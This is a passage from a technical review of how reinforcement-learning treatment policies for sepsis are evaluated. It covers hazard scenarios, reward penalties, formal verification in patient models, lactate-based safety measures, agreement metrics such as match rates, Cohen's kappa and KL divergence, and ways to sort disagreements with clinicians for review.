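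| Scenario | Condition (pressures in mm Hg) | Unsafe action | Decision points with the condition | Clinicians' unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| C | MAP 55 or less and CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, and over 10 litres of fluid retained | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

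Clinicians gave little or no treatment at 53.7% of the decision points with a MAP below 55. Because no clear cut-off separates low, normal and high blood pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. In scenario C, which had few cases, the difference could have been due to chance.

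Over all four scenarios, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe choices, or 2.2% of all decision points, and the AI Clinician made 20,079, or 2.0%. The clinicians' four counts in the table add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the stated total. The difference could come from counting decisions that meet two definitions twice, but a misprint is at least as likely. A and C can share at most 356 decisions, so B and D would have to share at least 644 to account for the rest.

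The policy did only modestly better than clinicians, making about 93 unsafe choices for every 100 of theirs, even though Festor and colleagues describe these choices as obviously dangerous. Scenario A accounts for about seven in ten of the clinicians' unsafe choices, so a policy could do much worse in scenario D without changing the total much. Each scenario therefore needs its own rate, as each guideline rule does. The list of scenarios should also be final before scoring starts, because adding or dropping one changes the result. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, a web page about the project, mentions five scenarios, while the article reports four.

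### Hidden reasons and repeated patients

Some of the clinicians' choices that were counted as unsafe were probably sound. Festor and colleagues trained a model to predict these choices. In scenario A, clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated when the patient had less organ failure, lower lactate and no sedation. They may have been tolerating a low reading in someone who was otherwise fairly well. The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors were withdrawing treatment, but acknowledges that some dying patients remained. In scenario B, a doctor may raise the pressure on purpose, for example to keep blood flowing to the brain when its arteries go into spasm after a haemorrhage.

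The comparison favours the policy when the data omit the context for a doctor's decision. If a doctor rightly withholds a vasopressor from a dying patient, the test counts that decision as unsafe and would count a policy's recommendation to give the drug as safe. This bias could be large or small. Clinicians could measure it by reading the full notes for a random sample of the flagged decisions and counting how many had a good reason.

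The statistical test has a separate problem. Festor and colleagues compared the two hazard rates in each scenario with

z = (policy's rate − clinicians' rate) ÷ √(p(1 − p) × 2/N)

where p is the average of the two rates and N is the number of decision points with the condition. The formula assumes that every decision point is a separate piece of evidence. But if the data came from about as many admissions as the 2018 study (17,083), each admission supplied nearly 58 decision points on average. A patient whose pressure stays at 52 all night may produce a long run of nearly identical decisions.

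The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decision points per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose patients in scenario A contributed ten points each, with a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 5.5 times as large, so z is divided by the square root of 5.5, about 2.3. A z of 4 falls to 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

The formula also treats the policy's and the clinicians' choices as two unrelated samples, although both concern the same decision points. If the policy and the clinicians tend to make mistakes on the same patients, this makes the difference look less certain than it is. The two errors have opposite effects on how certain the difference looks, so the published significance levels are hard to interpret. A better analysis would repeatedly resample whole patients with replacement and recalculate the difference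 between the two rates each time.

### Adding a penalty to the reward

Festor and colleagues next trained a new version of the policy, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a decision in the training data met one of the four definitions of an unsafe choice. They set the size of this penalty by trial and error. The retrained policy made 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original policy. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which the team thinks may be a way of correcting untreated low blood pressure.

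The penalty did not come close to eliminating unsafe choices. A penalty makes an action less attractive without forbidding it the way a filter would. The AI Clinician's grouping of patients may also have contributed. A group with an average MAP of 60 can include a patient at 54, and if the retrained policy kept those groups, it could not treat that patient differently from the rest.

As with guideline rules built into training, the improvement mainly shows that training worked, because the team counted the same four kinds of choice it had penalised, in the same data. The original policy's count of 20,079 is more informative. A stronger test of the retrained policy would use new patients and other hazards. Festor and colleagues name some, such as giving a rapid dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

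They conclude that the added safety reduced performance only slightly, based on an off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate how patients would fare under a new policy. The median value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. They point out that the penalties alone lower the retrained policy's score. If survival did not change, about one penalised choice for every three patients would explain the whole drop of 9.5 points. But the same drop could mean that mortality rose by almost 5 percentage points, if the final reward was still +100 for survival and −100 for death and discounting is ignored. Scoring both policies with the original reward would separate the two explanations.

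The estimates are also implausible as survival forecasts. A value of 99.5 on that scale corresponds to a mortality of 0.25%, but the disease kills about a quarter of the people who get it.

### Sudden changes of dose

All four scenarios test one decision at a time, so a policy could pass them and still recommend no norepinephrine at one step and a very high dose at the next. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine within seconds or minutes, so dose changes take effect quickly. A sharp increase in dose can cause dangerously high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm, and a sharp decrease can make blood pressure collapse. A test has to compare consecutive doses to catch this hazard.

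An earlier study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), trained a policy with a published deep learning method and examined its recommendations for 2,160 test patients. For each patient, it recorded the largest change in vasopressor dose from one step to the next. The largest possible change was between no vasopressor and the top dose level, which has a median of 0.786 µg/kg/min. Clinicians made a change that large for 2.6% of patients, while the learned policy recommended one for 35%. Each patient counts once, so long runs of similar decisions cannot inflate the sample.

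Jia and colleagues then added the difference from the previous dose to the state, so that the policy had information about how much it was changing the dose. They also added a penalty to the training objective for dose changes above 0.75. With both additions, the share of patients with a maximum jump fell to 7.9%. The policy had not trained on these patients, so the improvement carried over to new patients, though only for the hazard that the penalty targeted.

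The policy's five median doses are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a change between zero and the top dose exceeds the 0.75 limit. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, which avoids the penalty and passes the test, though it would hardly be gentler on the patient than a jump from zero. A better test would report the whole distribution of dose changes, or count every jump to the top dose from the two or three lowest.

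The 2021 paper requires sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" and concludes that the modified policy meets this requirement. It does not define "close", and the modified policy still makes sudden changes about three times as often as clinicians do. Part of the improvement may come from using the drug less. The first policy recommended a vasopressor 38% of the time and the modified one 24%, compared with 15% for clinicians.

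The safety measure lowered the estimated value from 10.9 for the first policy to 8.07 for the modified one. The clinicians' estimated value was 7.16, so about three quarters of the estimated advantage over them disappeared. Jia and colleagues added their penalty to the training objective and didn't change the reward, so a harsher reward can't explain the drop, although it might for the AI Clinician. The estimate does, however, depend on a model fitted to past records.

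As with running fluid totals, a test on records can't show the sequence of doses a policy would produce if it were used to choose every dose. Predicting that sequence requires a model of how patients respond.

### Verifying a policy inside a model of patients

Formal verification uses a mathematical description of a system to calculate whether, or with what probability, the system will reach a given condition. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies it to a sepsis policy. COOL-MC is a program that combines a learned policy with a model of its environment and passes the result to a verification tool. The patient model, ICU-Sepsis, is a public benchmark built by other researchers from about 17,000 patient records in MIMIC-III. It has 717 states and 25 actions, which are the usual combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. For each state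 and action, it lists the probability of moving to every other state, including survival and death.

Once a policy fixes the action in every state, the chance of any outcome can be calculated from the transition probabilities. Gross illustrates the format with a model of two patient states. In the first state, one treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to the second state with probability 0.7. In the second state, 80% of patients survive. A policy that chooses this treatment therefore has a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The other treatment leads to death with probability 0.6 and to the second state with probability 0.4, which gives a survival probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Every policy in this model has a survival probability between 0.32 and 0.86.

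The same calculation on the full model gives a survival rate between 63.3% and 87.5% for any policy. Gross trained a policy that reaches the upper limit. He first had it imitate the best policy that the verification tool had found, then continued training with a *shield*, a filter that replaces an action before it takes effect. The shield treated an action as safe, and allowed it, only if it was optimal for survival in the model, and no clinician had listed any forbidden doses.

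Hazard scenarios would fit easily into this framework. An analyst can label every state with low blood pressure in which the policy gives no vasopressor, then ask for the probability that a patient ever reaches such a state. Because this probability is per patient, it would avoid the problem of repeated decision points. Gross mentions such a question about withheld vasopressors but does not report an answer. He does report that the chance of reaching a low-pressure state is at least 52.7% under any policy. "Low" here means the lowest quarter of the model's states, not a clinical threshold such as 55.

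The analysis revealed a weakness that the survival figure did not show. Gross tested how much the policy's choices depended on each of its 47 inputs. In 93.4% of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This works in the model, where past doses are related to illness as they were in the records, but it could fail in a hospital where clinicians dose differently.

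The guarantee covers only the model because the calculation is exact but its inputs are estimates. If the 80% survival in the small example came from 8 survivors among 10 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The policy's survival probability could then be from about 0.61 to 0.98, but verification would still return 0.86. The probabilities in ICU-Sepsis also reflect care between 2001 and 2012, and confounding affects them as it does any estimate from records.

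The lower limit of 63.3% is a further reason for caution, because even a policy designed to kill as many patients as possible would leave almost two thirds alive. Clinicians seldom gave treatments they expected to be disastrous, so the records contain little evidence of how badly such treatments turn out. A model built from these records may underestimate the dangers that a safety test is meant to find. The benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning.

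### Measuring time spent in danger

The probability of ever reaching a dangerous state does not show how long a patient stays there or how bad it gets. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, measure both in simulated patients. They fitted a separate simulator to the records of each of 770 people with sepsis and let policies treat 70 of these simulated patients for 96 hours. Time runs continuously, so the simulator also tracks what happens between decisions. The safety limit is a blood lactate of 4 mmol/L, and there are four measures:

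- the percentage of time below the limit
- the number of hours at or above it
- the highest lactate reached
- the excess over the limit, added up over time

These measures can rank patients differently. With a limit of 4, a patient who spends ten hours at 4.5 has an excess of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and one who spends two hours at 9 has an excess of 5 × 2 = 10. The first patient was above the limit five times as long, but the second had twice the excess and a much higher peak.

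A policy can also be more effective than another but less safe. Among policies trained on the patient's own simulator, one had an average organ-failure score of 5.4 (lower is better) and left patients above the lactate limit for 9.3 hours on average. Another had a slightly worse score, 5.7, but left patients above the limit for only 2.2 hours. Most patients never crossed the limit, and a few who started with high lactate account for most of the time above it, so the average times describe few patients well.

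The second policy was trained with a penalty for crossing the limit, so its result partly reflects that training. Wang and colleagues' results for unfamiliar patients matter more, because a policy trained on a patient's own simulator has information that no hospital would have when a new patient arrives. When they trained one policy for all patients and tested it on people whose data it had not used, the penalty gave no consistent benefit. With fixed decision times, it reduced the hours above the limit from 10.0 to 8.9 under one training method and increased them from 8.5 to 10.4 under another.

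Studies choose different limits. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), which simulates the same three treatments (oxygen, vasopressor and fluid), sets the limit at 8.5 mmol/L. A patient who stayed at 6 mmol/L throughout would always be unsafe under one limit and never under the other.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that matching a patient's recorded course does not validate a simulator's predictions for treatments the patient never had. The simulators are also guided by equations in which lactate rises with vasopressor and falls with fluid, although a learned correction can alter this. A policy that gives a lot of fluid could therefore score well on all four lactate measures while overloading the patient, the danger that scenario D in the AI Clinician study was written to detect.

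## Measuring agreement with clinicians' recorded decisions

Guideline rules and hazard scenarios cover only some decisions. The records contain a clinician's choice for every decision, so an analyst can compare all of a policy's recommendations with what clinicians did. The result depends heavily on what the analyst counts as agreement.

### Exact matches and near matches

The strictest measure counts only exact matches:

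agreement rate = (decisions at which the policy recommends the action the clinician took) ÷ (all decisions)

Nambiar and colleagues call this the model concordance rate. In their diabetes study, the policy trained with conservative Q-learning matched the clinicians at 62.5% of visits, and the double deep Q-network matched them at 1.5%. Picking one of the 13 options at random would match at 7.7% of visits, whatever the clinicians did. The network scored below chance because it usually recommended adding a drug, while clinicians usually changed nothing.

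Matching clinicians on a pair of doses is harder than matching them on either dose alone. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. It matched the clinicians' choice on fluid volume 67.6% of the time and on vasopressors 90.5% of the time. It must therefore have matched both choices between 58.1% and 67.6% of the time, with the lower figure applying if it never differed from the clinicians on both at once.

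Exact matching counts a recommendation one dose level away from the clinician's the same as one four levels away. Analysts therefore sometimes accept near matches, but a loose standard can hide large differences. Sesen and colleagues' lung cancer program had a second mode, which recommended the treatment with the best predicted one-year survival. Its exact match rate with the doctors was 27%, compared with 57% for the guideline rules. When the team also counted partial matches, in which the recommendation included or overlapped with the recorded treatment, such as surgery followed by chemotherapy when the patient had surgery alone, the rates rose to 76% and 79%, respectively. The survival mode almost always recommended surgery, often combined with another treatment, and a combined plan overlaps with many recorded treatments.

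For doses, a near match is usually defined by a tolerance. The AI Clinician's designers counted a vasopressor dose as very close to the recommended one if it was within 0.02 µg/kg/min or 10%, whichever was smaller. They reported that patients in their test database received such a dose 58% of the time. For fluids, the figure was 36%, with a tolerance of 10 mL per hour or 10%.

These tolerances are much narrower than the policy's own dose levels. Suppose the policy picks vasopressor level 3 (0.08–0.22 µg/kg/min) and the median dose in that level is 0.15. The tolerance is 0.015, so a clinician's dose of 0.10 does not count as a match, even though it is in the same level. When the policy recommends no drug, the tolerance is zero, so the recommendation matches only if the clinician gave none.

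That last case accounts for most of the 58%. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician recommended them 30% of the time. Clinicians therefore chose no drug in 83% of decisions and the policy in 70%, so both must have chosen no drug in at least 53%. Few people would want to use a policy that never recommended a vasopressor, but it would have matched clinicians' decisions 83% of the time, compared with 58% for the AI Clinician.

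### The mean dose gap

Instead of counting matches, an analyst can average the dose gap, the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended. If the average keeps the sign of each gap, gaps in opposite directions cancel. A policy that recommends 0.1 µg/kg/min more than clinicians gave for half its patients and 0.1 less for the rest has a mean gap of zero. The gaps could easily cancel for the AI Clinician's fluid recommendations, because clinicians gave more than recommended about as often as they gave less. With vasopressors, clinicians gave less at 75% of the mismatches, and the median shortfall among patients who received less than the policy recommended was 0.13 µg/kg/min.

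Averaging the absolute size of the gaps prevents the cancelling. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) turns this average into an agreement score for each patient:

score = 1 − average of (|dose given − dose recommended| ÷ highest recorded dose of that drug)

The average runs over all drugs and time steps. Dividing by the highest dose puts different drugs on one scale but makes the score depend on a single extreme record. If a norepinephrine study used this formula and the highest recorded dose were 2 µg/kg/min, a policy that recommended no norepinephrine for a patient receiving 0.2 µg/kg/min would score 0.90. If another patient had once received 4 µg/kg/min, the same recommendation would score 0.95.

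Scores like this usually look high, because most doses are small compared with the largest. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, plotted the doses in MIMIC-III sepsis records and found a long tail of large doses. When they divided the nonzero doses into quarters, the typical doses in the lower three were almost the same on the scale of the whole range. A policy that leaves a moderately ill patient untreated makes only a small error on that scale.

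### Cohen's kappa

The no-vasopressor policy does well on exact match because the drug is uncommon. In an invented example, clinicians give a vasopressor at 170 of 1,000 decisions, so a policy that never recommends it matches them at the other 830. A liberal policy that recommends it at 300 decisions, including 150 of the clinicians' 170, also matches them at 830.

| No-drug policy | Clinician gave the drug | Clinician gave none | Total |
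|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends none | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

| Liberal policy | Clinician gave the drug | Clinician gave none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the drug | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Recommends none | 20 | 680 | 700 |

Both policies agree with the clinicians at 830 decisions, or 83%. Cohen's kappa separates them by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

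κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the policy and the clinicians chose independently, each at their own overall rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For the no-drug policy, pₑ = 0.17 × 0 + 0.83 × 1 = 0.83, so κ = 0. For the liberal policy, pₑ = 0.17 × 0.30 + 0.83 × 0.70 = 0.632, so κ = (0.83 − 0.632) ÷ (1 − 0.632) = 0.54.

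The AI Clinician chose vasopressors at 30% of decisions and the comparison clinicians at 17%, so both chose no drug at a minimum of 53% of decisions. Any excess over 53% equals the share of decisions at which both chose the drug. Decisions at which both chose no drug count as matches, and only 58% of all decisions matched, so both chose the drug at no more than 5%. Chance alone would produce 17% × 30% = 5.1%. Taken literally, the published figures put kappa for the decision whether to give vasopressors at about zero or below.

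The figures may not all describe the same set of decisions, though. If clinicians gave less than recommended at 75% of the mismatches, they did so at 31.5% of all decisions, yet the policy recommended a vasopressor at only 30%. A table like the two above would resolve the discrepancy, and any study that reports an agreement rate could include one.

Kappa ignores the direction of disagreement. If clinicians had given the drug at 300 decisions and the policy had recommended it at 170, with 150 in common, kappa would still be 0.54. But the policy would then withhold the drug at 150 decisions where clinicians gave it, whereas the liberal policy adds the drug where they withheld it. With several dose levels, ordinary kappa also treats a small difference in dose the same as a large one. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for similar doses, but the analyst has to choose the weights.

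Kappa also changes with how common the treatment is. The liberal policy recommends the drug at 88% of the decisions where clinicians gave it and 18% of those where they didn't. In a unit with sicker patients, where clinicians give the drug at half of the decisions, the same two percentages produce a kappa of 0.70. The policy is no better there, so comparing kappas between hospitals can mislead.

Kappa is still useful for comparing recommendations on the same patients. Sesen and colleagues found a kappa of 0.36 when the lung cancer program used guideline rules and 0.09 when it used predicted survival. The partial-match rates for the two modes, 79% and 76%, showed little of that difference.

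### Policies that give probabilities

Some policies give a probability for each action instead of a single recommendation. An analyst can then take the probability that the policy gave to the clinician's action, π(a | s), and average it over all decisions. If a policy puts 45% on the clinician's dose and 55% on the next level, that decision scores 0.45, whereas it would score 0 if the policy's most probable action had to match the clinician's exactly.

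The average probability that a policy gives to clinicians' recorded actions doesn't show how much that probability varies between decisions. A policy that gives every recorded action a probability of 0.5 has the same average as one that gives half of them 1 and the other half 0, but the second policy rules out the clinician's action in half of the decisions.

The measure also adds little when the probabilities are artificial. To estimate survival, Sun and Tang "softened" their policies by putting 90% of the probability on the recommended action and dividing the other 10% in proportion to the estimated clinician policy. The average probability of the clinician's action is then 0.9 times the exact match rate plus 0.1 times the average probability that the clinician policy gives that action. If the match rate is 40% and the clinician policy's average is 0.3, the result is 0.39, almost the same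 as the match rate.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of probabilities as a whole. In state s it is

D = sum over all actions a of π₀(a | s) × ln[π₀(a | s) ÷ π(a | s)]

where π₀ is the clinician policy, and the analyst averages D over the states. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. If clinicians divide evenly between two treatments and a policy gives them 55% and 45%, D is 0.005. If the policy gives them 90% and 10%, D is 0.51. Swapping π and π₀ in the formula changes the latter figure to 0.37, so a study has to state the order. In the order shown, D is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything clinicians did. A policy that always recommends a single action will therefore have an infinite divergence unless the analyst softens it or every clinician agrees with it.

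The larger difficulty is that nobody observes π₀. The records contain one choice per decision, and when the state consists of dozens of continuous measurements, no two patients share a state. Sun and Tang estimate π₀ by finding the most similar recorded decisions and calculating the fraction in which clinicians chose each action. If clinicians chose a certain dose in 3 of the 20 most similar decisions, its estimated probability is 0.15, and a dose they chose in none of the 20 gets zero. Nambiar and colleagues fit a regression model instead. The same policy can be closer to one estimate than to the other.

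### One study, seven measures

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) reports most of these measures for two policies trained on MIMIC-III sepsis records, each choosing among the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. One uses implicit Q-learning, a method that estimates values only for actions in the records. The other adds a penalty for state-action pairs that are far from their ten nearest neighbours in the data.

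| Measure | Implicit Q-learning | With distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 68.68% | 64.16% |
| Average probability of the clinician's action | 0.574 | 0.568 |
| KL divergence | 0.0057 | 0.0052 |
| Match in each patient's last few steps | 75.02% | 86.39% |
| Vasopressor dose deviation | 0.496 | 0.572 |
| Fluid dose deviation | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Agreement on extreme actions | 98.42% | 97.86% |

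The unpenalised policy is closer to the clinicians on five measures, and the penalised one is closer on KL divergence and in the last few steps. Both KL divergences are small, about the same as between an even split and a 55–45 split, although each policy disagrees with the clinicians at around a third of decisions. These results are compatible because, if clinicians vary in what they do for similar patients, a policy can reproduce their probabilities almost perfectly and still fail to match a particular clinician's choice.

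Wanjari interprets the penalised policy's lower overall match with clinicians as a sign that it improves on them, and its higher match near the end as a sign that it handles discharge and crises well. Either reading might be right, but if a policy can get credit for less agreement in one place and more in another, almost any set of results will look good. Analysts can guard against this by writing down beforehand where they expect the policy to differ from clinicians.

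The 98% for extreme actions is also less reassuring than it looks, because the definition includes no treatment as well as very high doses of both drugs, and giving little or nothing is common in these records. The dose deviations have no stated unit. A vasopressor deviation of 0.5 would be modest if it meant half a dose level, but alarming if it meant 0.5 µg/kg/min, since the AI Clinician's top dose level starts at 0.45 µg/kg/min.

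### What to compare a rate with

Match rates, like adherence rates, need reference values. The simplest is the match rate of a policy that always chooses the most common action. In Nambiar and colleagues' diabetes data, clinicians chose "no change" at 64.0% of visits, so always choosing "no change" would have matched their decisions slightly more often than the conservative policy did (62.5%). In the sepsis data from the same study, the most common action was the lowest level of both drugs, which made up 27.1% of decisions, and the policy matched 30.1% of decisions.

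A policy can fall below this reference for good reasons. Nambiar and colleagues also trained versions on data resampled so that rare actions appeared more often. In diabetes, the version trained on the most evenly balanced actions matched clinicians at only 41.3% of visits, but its appropriate intensification rate rose to 76.1%. If clinicians were too slow to step up treatment, some of that lost agreement was an improvement, though how much cannot be determined from the match rate.

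A more demanding reference policy chooses clinicians' most common action in each state. Gottesman and colleagues used such a policy to represent the closest match to doctors' practice that a program can achieve with one recommendation per state. No such program can have a higher match rate. For example, if clinicians in some state choose three treatments 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a single recommendation can match them at most 60% of the time. For drug doses, repeating the previous dose is another useful comparison, because clinicians often leave an infusion running unchanged. A policy that receives the last dose as an input can match those decisions by copying it.

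Agreement between clinicians is also a natural standard, but records rarely show it because one clinician or team made each decision. To measure it, researchers have to show the same cases to several clinicians. Their choices can vary widely. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment with deliberately complex sepsis cases, physicians without AI advice chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case.

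A policy can agree with clinicians more often than they agree with each other just by being consistent, without having better judgement. In the state with the 60–30–10 split, two clinicians choosing independently would agree 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. A policy that always picked the most common treatment would agree with each of them 60% of the time, which is 14 percentage points more.

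The remaining comparison is between a policy and retrained versions of itself. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's designers, sorted the measurements of 19,275 sepsis patients into 100 groups and learned a policy that treated each group as one state. They then repeated the procedure four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the grouping algorithm. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original 26% of the time (±5 points). With 200 groups instead of 100, agreement with the original fell to 14% (±2 points). Choosing among the 25 possible treatments at random would give 4% agreement.

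About three in four recommendations therefore depended on an arbitrary setting. If a rerun would have changed a recommendation, whether it matches the clinician's decision for that patient is partly luck. The experiment does not show that the differences would have harmed anyone. Several treatments may have had nearly equal estimated values, so that a slight change in the groups changed which one ranked highest. In that case the policy has no real basis for choosing among them, and the program should present them as tied.

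The experiment used a deliberately simple grouping, so 26% shouldn't be taken as typical of all learned policies. But the check takes little effort. The AI Clinician's designers built 500 versions from different groupings of patients and selected one by its estimated value. They could usefully have reported how often those 500 versions agreed with each other, alongside the 58% and 36%.

### How dose levels change the rate

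Exact matching on dose levels depends on where the boundaries are, so the same two doses can match on one scale but not on another. The AI Clinician's fluid levels are quartiles of the nonzero doses, while Sun and Tang set their boundaries by clinical relevance, at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 mL per four-hour step.

| Clinician's and policy's fluid over four hours | AI Clinician's levels | Levels divided at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 mL |
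|---|---|---|
| 60 mL and 450 mL | Levels 3 and 4: no match | Both under 500 mL: match |
| 600 mL and 2,500 mL | Both over 530 mL: match | Two levels apart: no match |

The quarters are coarse at large volumes, where mistakes are probably more dangerous. Levels of equal width would be finer there, but Gottesman and colleagues note that nearly all doses would fall into the first few levels, with very few observations for the sickest patients. If 90% of the nonzero doses were in the lowest of four equal levels, always choosing that level would match 90% of the time when clinicians gave the drug, compared with 25% for always choosing one of the quarters.

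Merging neighbouring dose levels can raise the match rate but never lower it, because doses that shared a level still do. A study with 12 treatment options, such as Sivaraman and colleagues', therefore tends to find higher agreement than one with 25, and the difference may have nothing to do with the policy. Reporting the match rate for two sets of levels, each alongside the rate from always choosing the most common action, shows how much the result depends on the boundaries between levels.

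Step length affects agreement in the same way. Suppose a clinician gives 1,000 mL in the first hour and nothing in the next three, while the policy recommends 250 mL every hour. With a four-hour step, both total 1,000 mL, so they agree. With Sun and Tang's hourly levels, which have boundaries at 125, 250 and 500 mL, they disagree in all four hours.

### Severity, treatment and hospital

As with guideline rules and hazard scenarios, an overall rate can hide poor results in a small group. If a policy matches clinicians at 95% of 900 decisions for stable patients and 30% of 100 decisions for patients in severe shock, its overall rate is 88.5%. This could easily happen in practice. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies tend to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm recommended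 an approach that clinicians had hardly ever tried with them.

Sesen and colleagues found that doctors' decisions matched the guideline rules much less often in locally advanced (stage III) lung cancer than in early disease. Stage III covers the widest range of tumours, and doctors' decisions vary more at that stage. The team suggests that low agreement may be a sign of hard cases as well as faults in the rules.

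Separate rates for each treatment reveal whether a policy matches clinicians only on the common ones. A suitable measure is specific agreement:

specific agreement on a treatment = 2 × (decisions at which both chose it) ÷ (clinicians' total for it + policy's total for it)

In the vasopressor example, specific agreement on giving the drug is zero for the no-drug policy and 2 × 150 ÷ (170 + 300) = 64% for the liberal one. Specific agreement on withholding it is nearly equal for the two policies, at 91% and 89%. With the lung cancer rules, the overall match was 57%, but specific agreement was 77% for surgery alone and only 10% for chemotherapy followed by radiotherapy.

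Agreement rates should be calculated separately for each hospital because clinicians' habits differ between hospitals, and a policy may have learned from only one hospital, as the AI Clinician did. Suppose that for some kind of patient, clinicians give fluid 80% of the time in one hospital and 20% in another. A policy that always recommends fluid for these patients agrees with clinicians 80% of the time in the first hospital and 20% in the second. If both hospitals have the same number of these patients, the pooled rate is 50%, which is far from the rate in either hospital.

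Some differences between hospitals come from record-keeping. The AI Clinician's designers excluded 331 of the 459 units in their test database because they had too little usable data on fluids and vasopressors. In a unit that rarely charts doses, clinicians can appear to disagree with a policy when they gave the recommended dose but didn't record it.

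## Examining disagreements and the reasons for a recommendation

An agreement rate shows how often a policy and clinicians disagree, but not what they disagree about. Clinicians have to read individual cases to find the disagreements that could harm patients, and there are usually too many to read them all. For example, a policy that matches clinicians on 60% of 200,000 decisions disagrees with them on the other 80,000. Sorting the disagreements into groups first lets reviewers spend their time on the groups most likely to contain mistakes.

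### Crossing agreement with adherence

The sorting can start with decisions to which a guideline rule applies. For each one, an analyst records whether the recommendation matches the clinician's action and whether it satisfies the rule. In an invented test set of 1,000 such decisions, the counts might be:

| | Recommendation satisfies the rule | Recommendation breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the clinician's action | 620 | 130 |
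| Different from the clinician's action | 170 | 80 |

The most worrying decisions are those at which the policy departs from both the clinician and the guideline. With an agreement rate of 75% and an adherence rate of 79%, their number could be anything from 0 to 210, so reporting only the two rates leaves it unknown.

The 620 decisions that match the clinician and satisfy the rule need the least attention. Clinicians should still read a random sample, because the rule may not suit the patient, or the policy may have matched the clinician for a poor reason, such as copying the previous dose. If they read 60 cases from different patients and find no serious problem, the share of these decisions with a serious problem is probably below about 5% (3 ÷ 60).

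In the 130 decisions where both the policy and the clinician break the rule, the policy has probably learned a clinical habit from the records. Reviewers should check the notes for a shared reason behind the clinicians' choices. If they find a sound one, such as a decision to stop aggressive care, the analyst can count those cases separately. If they find only an outdated habit, the developer should block the action, however often clinicians chose it.

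The 170 decisions where the policy satisfies the rule but differs from the clinician may include improvements. If the clinician's action also satisfied the rule, the guideline permits both actions and gives no basis for choosing between them. If the clinician's action violated the rule, the clinician either made a mistake or had a reason that is missing from the policy's data.

Reviewers should read all 80 decisions that differ from the clinician's and break the rule. If the rule comes from a strong recommendation, the developer should block the action unless reviewers find a reason to allow it for that particular patient. If the recommendation is conditional, an expert panel can decide whether the action is acceptable.

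### Direction, severity and support

Three more properties help reviewers choose which cases to read first, including cases that no guideline rule covers:

1. *Direction.* Does the policy recommend more treatment than the clinician gave, less, or more of one drug and less of the other?
2. *Severity.* How ill was the patient just before the decision? In sepsis, the usual measure is the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24.
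3. *Support.* How often did clinicians give the recommended treatment in the same state, as a number and as a share?

If many disagreements have the same direction, similar severity and little support in the data, the policy's training is a likely cause. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) used the AI Clinician's released code to train a copy on 20,090 intensive care admissions, and found this pattern in the copy. They searched for states in which clinicians had given the recommended treatment at most 1% of the time and had usually treated less aggressively.

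In one such state, most of the patients' readings were nearly normal. Of the 632 decisions in that state in the training data, the clinicians' most common choice, made 161 times, was 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg/kg/min, a combination that clinicians had chosen only six times.

Six patients are too few to show that the rare treatment was better, even though all six survived and 13 of the 161 patients who got the common treatment died. If both treatments carried the same 8% risk of death, all six would survive about 60% of the time. Even if the rare treatment carried a 39% risk, all six would survive about one time in twenty.

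The same pattern appeared in many other states. In the 100 states with the least support, clinicians had given the recommended treatment an average of 6.4 times per state. Their most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them. In 49, the recommended dose was in the upper half of nonzero doses. These 100 states made up 26% of the training data.

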